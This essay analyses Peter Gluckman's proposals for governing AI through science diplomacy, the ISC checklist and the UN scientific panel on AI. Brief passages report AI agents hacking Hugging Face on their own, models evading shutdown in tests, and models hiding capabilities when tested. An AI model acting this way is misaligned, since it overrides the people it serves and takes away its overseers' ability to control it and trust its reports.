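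AI resembles a global commons in the sense that countries share exposure to the harm it can cause. The leading models themselves are not a shared resource like the fish of the high seas, since companies own them and charge for their use.

How much national regulation can achieve depends on the country. The EU, China and California can do a good deal alone. A small country can regulate how its own hospitals and police use AI, but it has to accept the models more or less as they are, under whatever safety rules others have written, if any. Gluckman's claim is too strong if it applies to every state, but it is about right for New Zealand, and most countries are closer to New Zealand's position than to the EU's.

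### Blocs, standards and advisers

Gluckman does not expect a world regulator to do what national regulators cannot. In his 2025 address he said that the multilateral system is no longer fit for purpose and is unlikely to change effectively soon. Most of the remedies in the 2024 essay work around that system.

One option is agreement among like-minded states. Turekian and Gluckman's models for this are the GDPR and AUKUS, a security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. AUKUS is best known for its submarines but also covers joint work on AI, quantum technologies, cyber capabilities and electronic warfare. They suggest it could be the template for a wider Pacific bloc that trades technology freely. Members could share AI models and computing power under common security rules, which would ease the shortage Gluckman warns about, at least for countries in the bloc.

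AUKUS is an odd model for governing AI, however, because its members are building military technology together, and the pact does not commit them to restrain anything. A bloc of friendly countries may also deepen the division Gluckman wants to bridge. *Realism and the Politics of Knowledge* proposes that competing states use clubs, alliances, export controls and technical standards to change their relative power. If that is right, China would treat a Pacific technology bloc as a move against it and respond in kind.

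Many countries would also have to choose sides. The Georgetown professor who gave the example of Uganda also points out, in Issues in Science and Technology, that the 120 or so non-aligned nations do substantial science and often cooperate with Russia, China and other competitors of the United States. The argument for blocs is that their members can reach agreement. That makes blocs useful for sharing computers, but a rule against dangerous AI that excluded China would not cover one of the two leading developers.

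Shared technical standards could in principle apply across these divisions. A standard can specify how to test a model or document its data, and companies have a commercial reason to follow one that lets them sell in many countries. Turekian and Gluckman hope that coordinated AI standards will also narrow the digital gap between rich and poor countries and help with privacy and copyright. They recommend working through scientific bodies such as CODATA and the World Data System, which already set standards for handling data.

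Europe's experience with AI standards is discouraging. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements, so developers and regulators both have good reason to want standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. If standards take this long among countries that share a law and a market, agreement between technopoles will probably take longer.

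Gluckman's most modest proposal is for every foreign ministry to have people with expertise in science diplomacy. In April 2026 he called this a minimum, said it must be more than tokenistic, and noted that only a minority of countries outside Europe have it. An adviser could tell a diplomat whether anyone can verify a proposed limit on AI training, or whether a clause about "safe" models means anything that engineers could test. The 2017 paper recommends that such advisers have standing among scientists, access to expert teams and, ideally, connections with industry. Industry connections seem essential for AI, since companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. This remedy is cheap and would help even if all the others failed, but it improves a small country's judgement more than its bargaining power.

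### Brokers and back channels

The two remaining remedies are trusted scientific brokers and informal track 2 dialogue. Turekian and Gluckman's main example of a broker is the ISC, which Gluckman led at the time. Its members include academies from rival powers, so it can bring their scientists together when officials are not speaking. It has also worked with the World Health Organization on the lessons of the pandemic. It is at a disadvantage in AI because the companies that own the leading models are not members.

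Chinese and Western AI scientists already have a track 2 forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Since 2023 it has brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its main results are joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their ability to do any of these things.

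Agreeing on anything so specific was an achievement for scientists from rival powers, but their statement was not binding. Twenty-eight months later, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face on their own. It is debatable whether the damage was serious enough to cross the red line, but the scientists had clearly wanted developers to prevent this sort of behaviour.

Governments have since taken some steps. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit ended without a formal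 agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

It is hard to tell how much the scientists' talks contributed to this. The scientists had given officials a list of dangers to discuss, which is what track 2 is supposed to do. But according to AsiaOne, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had also made Beijing worry about AI-driven cyberattacks.

The new channel connects two governments, but either can use it only if it knows that something has gone wrong, and they will often depend on the companies to tell them. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents in July until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

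## What scientists should contribute: a checklist or a standing assessment of AI

Scientists could give governments information about AI that is independent of the companies. Around the end of 2022, leading scientists asked Gluckman whether the ISC would become an independent assessor of the technology. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, given at a reception in Paris in April 2024, he called the idea "superficially appealing" but said that discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels had shown it to be impractical. The ISC wrote a checklist instead.

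He did not say what made the role impractical, and spoke mostly about a gap between principles and regulation that he thought everyone had overlooked. International organisations had published broad principles for AI, which he considered easy to write and of little effect. Others wanted to move straight to regulation, but he asked, "What would you regulate and why?" He wanted the checklist to help governments move from the principles to deciding what to regulate and why.

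Gluckman and Sridhar drafted both versions. In the first, *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), the International Science Council (ISC) proposed to "produce and maintain" the checklist and, if the response was good, to set up an expert working group to develop it. The revised version, *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), mentions neither maintenance nor a working group. The ISC had declined to assess AI continuously, and it also seems to have dropped its plan to keep the checklist up to date.

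### What is on the checklist

The 2024 version has 74 criteria, each with one or more questions, in five groups: wellbeing, trade and economy, the environment, geostrategy, and the technology itself. The web edition of the International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* marks each criterion's source. The OECD's 2022 system for classifying AI supplied 38 of them, mostly technical, such as how developers collected the data and how much a system does without human involvement. Another 17 came from a 2018 report on digital technology and wellbeing that Gluckman co-wrote for INGSA, the science advisers' network he chaired. These cover subjects such as privacy, mental health and the news media. The other 19 were new, including everything on geostrategy and the environment.

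Users of the ISC's checklist must examine every criterion and treat none as a priority, though they can quickly set aside those that don't apply. Gluckman compared this to a pilot's checklist, which a pilot has to go through even when she expects to find nothing wrong. But the ISC's checklist has no right answers, and no answer stops a project the way a wrong answer on a pilot's checklist keeps the plane on the ground.

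The ISC suggests seven uses for the checklist. A government could work through the criteria when it drafts a national AI strategy, sets limits on its own departments' use of AI or looks for gaps in its laws. A company could use the criteria as the basis for the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. The ISC also recommends the checklist for spotting future risks, testing ethical principles and informing public debate.

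Evidence that governments have used the guide is harder to find. The International Science Council (ISC)'s *Unlocking the Future* (2024), which announced the guide, calls it "an indispensable tool" and says ministers would receive it at an OECD meeting, but names no government that planned to use it. The ISC also offers the checklist as an editable spreadsheet, and was still promoting it to decision-makers in its slides *Science and AI for the SDGs* (2025).

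### An illustration: Chinese models in American companies

The ISC has not published a worked example. The one below is an illustration and not the ISC's own analysis.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 23 July meeting on AI policy at which speakers said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Suppose American companies build products on Chinese models with downloadable weights, and Congress is considering banning these models from federal contract work and critical infrastructure.

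The table applies the seven geostrategic criteria to this case.

| Criterion | What it asks | Chinese models in American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision surveillance | Did developers train the system on data about people's behaviour or biology, and could someone use it to exploit them? | Hard to tell, because downloadable weights do not reveal the training data |
| Digital colonization | Could a state or company use the system and its data to control another country's population or undermine its jurisdiction? | The developer cannot monitor or switch off a downloaded copy, but could have built in a bias or a security flaw |
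| Geopolitical competition | Could the system stir competition between nations over data? | Yes, though the two countries are competing more for customers here |
| Shift in global powers | Do technology companies now hold powers once reserved for states? | Companies are deciding which country's technology American business relies on |
| Disinformation | Would the system help states or others to spread disinformation? | It could, since users can remove the safeguards |
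| Dual-use applications | Does the system have military as well as civilian uses? | Yes, as with any capable general-purpose model |
| Fragmentation of global order | Could separate clusters of regulation hinder cooperation and cause conflict? | A federal ban would add to the separation |

The last two criteria were new in 2024. The 2023 version asked about trade agreements but not about military use, a surprising omission for a paper co-written by a former defence scientist. (The web edition lists the second criterion as "digital competition", but the PDF's "digital colonization" fits the question better.)

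The nine economic criteria are more useful for deciding where a ban might make sense. One is whether a failure would affect essential services. A faulty model would be a nuisance at a food delivery company but could be dangerous at an electricity company, which is a reason to restrict only some uses. Another criterion is interoperability. Under the ban, a company with both federal and private customers might have to run two sets of models.

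Using a foreign AI model can both increase and reduce technological sovereignty. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that a company running a downloadable model can keep sensitive data on its own computers, and that the developer cannot revoke access. An American firm may therefore be more independent with a downloaded Chinese model than with an American one it reaches over the internet, though the United States as a whole may become more dependent on China for the next version.

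The checklist doesn't settle whether Congress should act, because it has no weights for comparing lower costs with a security risk and no threshold above which a risk is unacceptable. Two officials could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about the ban. Discussion also can't answer some of the factual questions, such as whether a particular Chinese model contains a hidden flaw, which someone has to test the model to learn.

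Some commenters on the 2023 version suggested adding case studies. Gluckman and Sridhar declined because it would be a large undertaking and might narrow people's ideas of how to use the checklist. They thought policymakers should do it with experts who knew the local context. That is reasonable where countries' values differ, but even one case would have shown whether officials can work through 74 criteria and reach a decision.

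### Extreme risks

Gluckman takes extreme risks from AI seriously, at least in general terms. Both versions say that some harms "could be existential in magnitude" and that enough credible experts have spoken up to justify "a relatively precautionary approach", which means taking care before anyone has proved the harm. The people consulted included Bengio, the astronomer Martin Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Gluckman and Sridhar call claims for and against AI "often hyperbolic", and in Paris Gluckman said he wanted societies to get beyond utopian and dystopian extremes.

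The criteria barely reflect the concern about existential harm. They cover human oversight and military use, but none directly addresses whether a system could help someone kill large numbers of people or whether its developers could lose control of it. The 2023 version covered whether methods existed to deal with "unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody had planned, but the 2024 version omits that phrase.

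The rule against priorities is also hard to reconcile with precaution, because it puts the format of a system's data on the same level as its degree of autonomy. Gluckman could reply that the rule only covers what to examine, and that people can weigh the answers afterwards. He probably intended this, but the guide does not describe how to weigh them, and precaution matters most at that stage.

### Who could run a standing assessment?

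In August 2024, four months after Gluckman's speech, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) named the ISC as a plausible host for the kind of work it had turned down. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, they argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically legitimate at once, and recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as the IPCC does for climate change. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI.

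The standing assessment already existed in an early form. Britain had launched an international scientific report on AI safety at its 2023 summit, with Bengio as chair. Pouget and colleagues thought the report had achieved a great deal in a short time but needed a permanent home and more countries. They compared three possible hosts, one of which was the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models.

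| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resilience to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| ISC | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The ISC did well on independence and inclusiveness because it is not a government body and has members all over the world. Its main weakness was funding, which often comes project by project. It would have needed new backers for an annual report and might have been vulnerable to pressure from them. Pouget and colleagues also doubted that it would have as much leverage with AI companies as a government. These are good reasons to think the role impractical, whether or not they were Gluckman's.

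They also describe what happens when scientists work at a distance from governments. The ISC's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research has produced robust findings on climate change, but governments have been slow to turn them into binding policy, as the long-running talks on marine reserves in the Southern Ocean show.

The safety report has continued without moving to the ISC. According to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control over the content.

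### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel.

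The design is close to one that Pouget and colleagues advised against. They feared that a scientist-led process inside the UN would dilute the content on AI risks and fail to win over governments, which would have little part in writing the report. The first fear has not come true so far. On 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, the panel published a preliminary report that bluntly warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

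The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. Evidence is hard to get partly because AI is hard to test. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or it may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and says there is growing evidence of cases in which they have not.

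It also documents how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the leading models. This evidence supports Gluckman's concern about small countries' access to computing power, but it also indicates that access alone would not let them inspect or influence the models they use.

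Checklist users could draw on these findings. For example, the panel can tell an official in Wellington that a developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, and the official can then judge how much that matters in a New Zealand hospital. Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, link the two projects. Both advised on the checklist, and Gill's office helped review candidates for the panel. Gluckman does not appear to have commented publicly on the panel.

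In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics. The emphases resemble the research interests of some prominent members, so readers cannot tell whether a topic was emphasized for its importance or because of who was on the panel. The ISC avoided this criticism by refusing to rank anything, but that gave governments little help in deciding what to do first. The panel would do better to keep its ranking and publish the reasons for it.

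### How governments responded in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The audience was larger and more varied than that of any earlier scientific report on AI.

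Governments focused on issues other than the panel's main warning. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. CADE's list of recurring themes from the co-chairs' summary includes the AI divide, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, but not the danger of losing control of AI systems.

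This is what one would expect from Gluckman's argument about national interests. Most countries do not build advanced models, and they want to share in the benefits before they discuss limits on laboratories elsewhere. The panel had covered both subjects, which may have helped. Some participants at the 23 July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract.

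### Speed and political backing

The case for a standing assessment depends on whether scientists can keep up with AI and still have enough political support for governments to act on their findings. The IPCC secures that support by having representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for those governments to reject the text later. But the procedure is slow, and the assessments take years.

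Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how the AI panel gave up much of this. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel therefore reports every year without governments' approval, and can publish shorter briefs in between, which get less scientific scrutiny. It also has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas member governments decided the IPCC's. The panel is also not fully independent of companies, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

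Even a yearly report may be too slow. The panel's example of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid a shutdown came from laboratory tests, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the report came out. The briefs could help the panel respond to such events, but only if companies disclose what happened. The ISC's checklist will go out of date more slowly because it consists of questions, but it would not have alerted anyone to the attack.

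The panel's greater disadvantage is that it cannot make companies open their models to inspection. The US government has agreements with five leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to evaluate their models before release. The best independent evidence may belong to one country, which has commercial and military reasons not to share all of it. A science envoy from a small state could usefully press for the panel to see some of those results, a more concrete task than promoting another set of principles. The US government might agree to share them if it wanted other countries to trust American models.

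The panel shows that a standing scientific assessment is possible, although the ISC would not have had the panel's UN mandate. It is less certain that governments will keep listening. The panel's members serve three-year terms, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Global Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.
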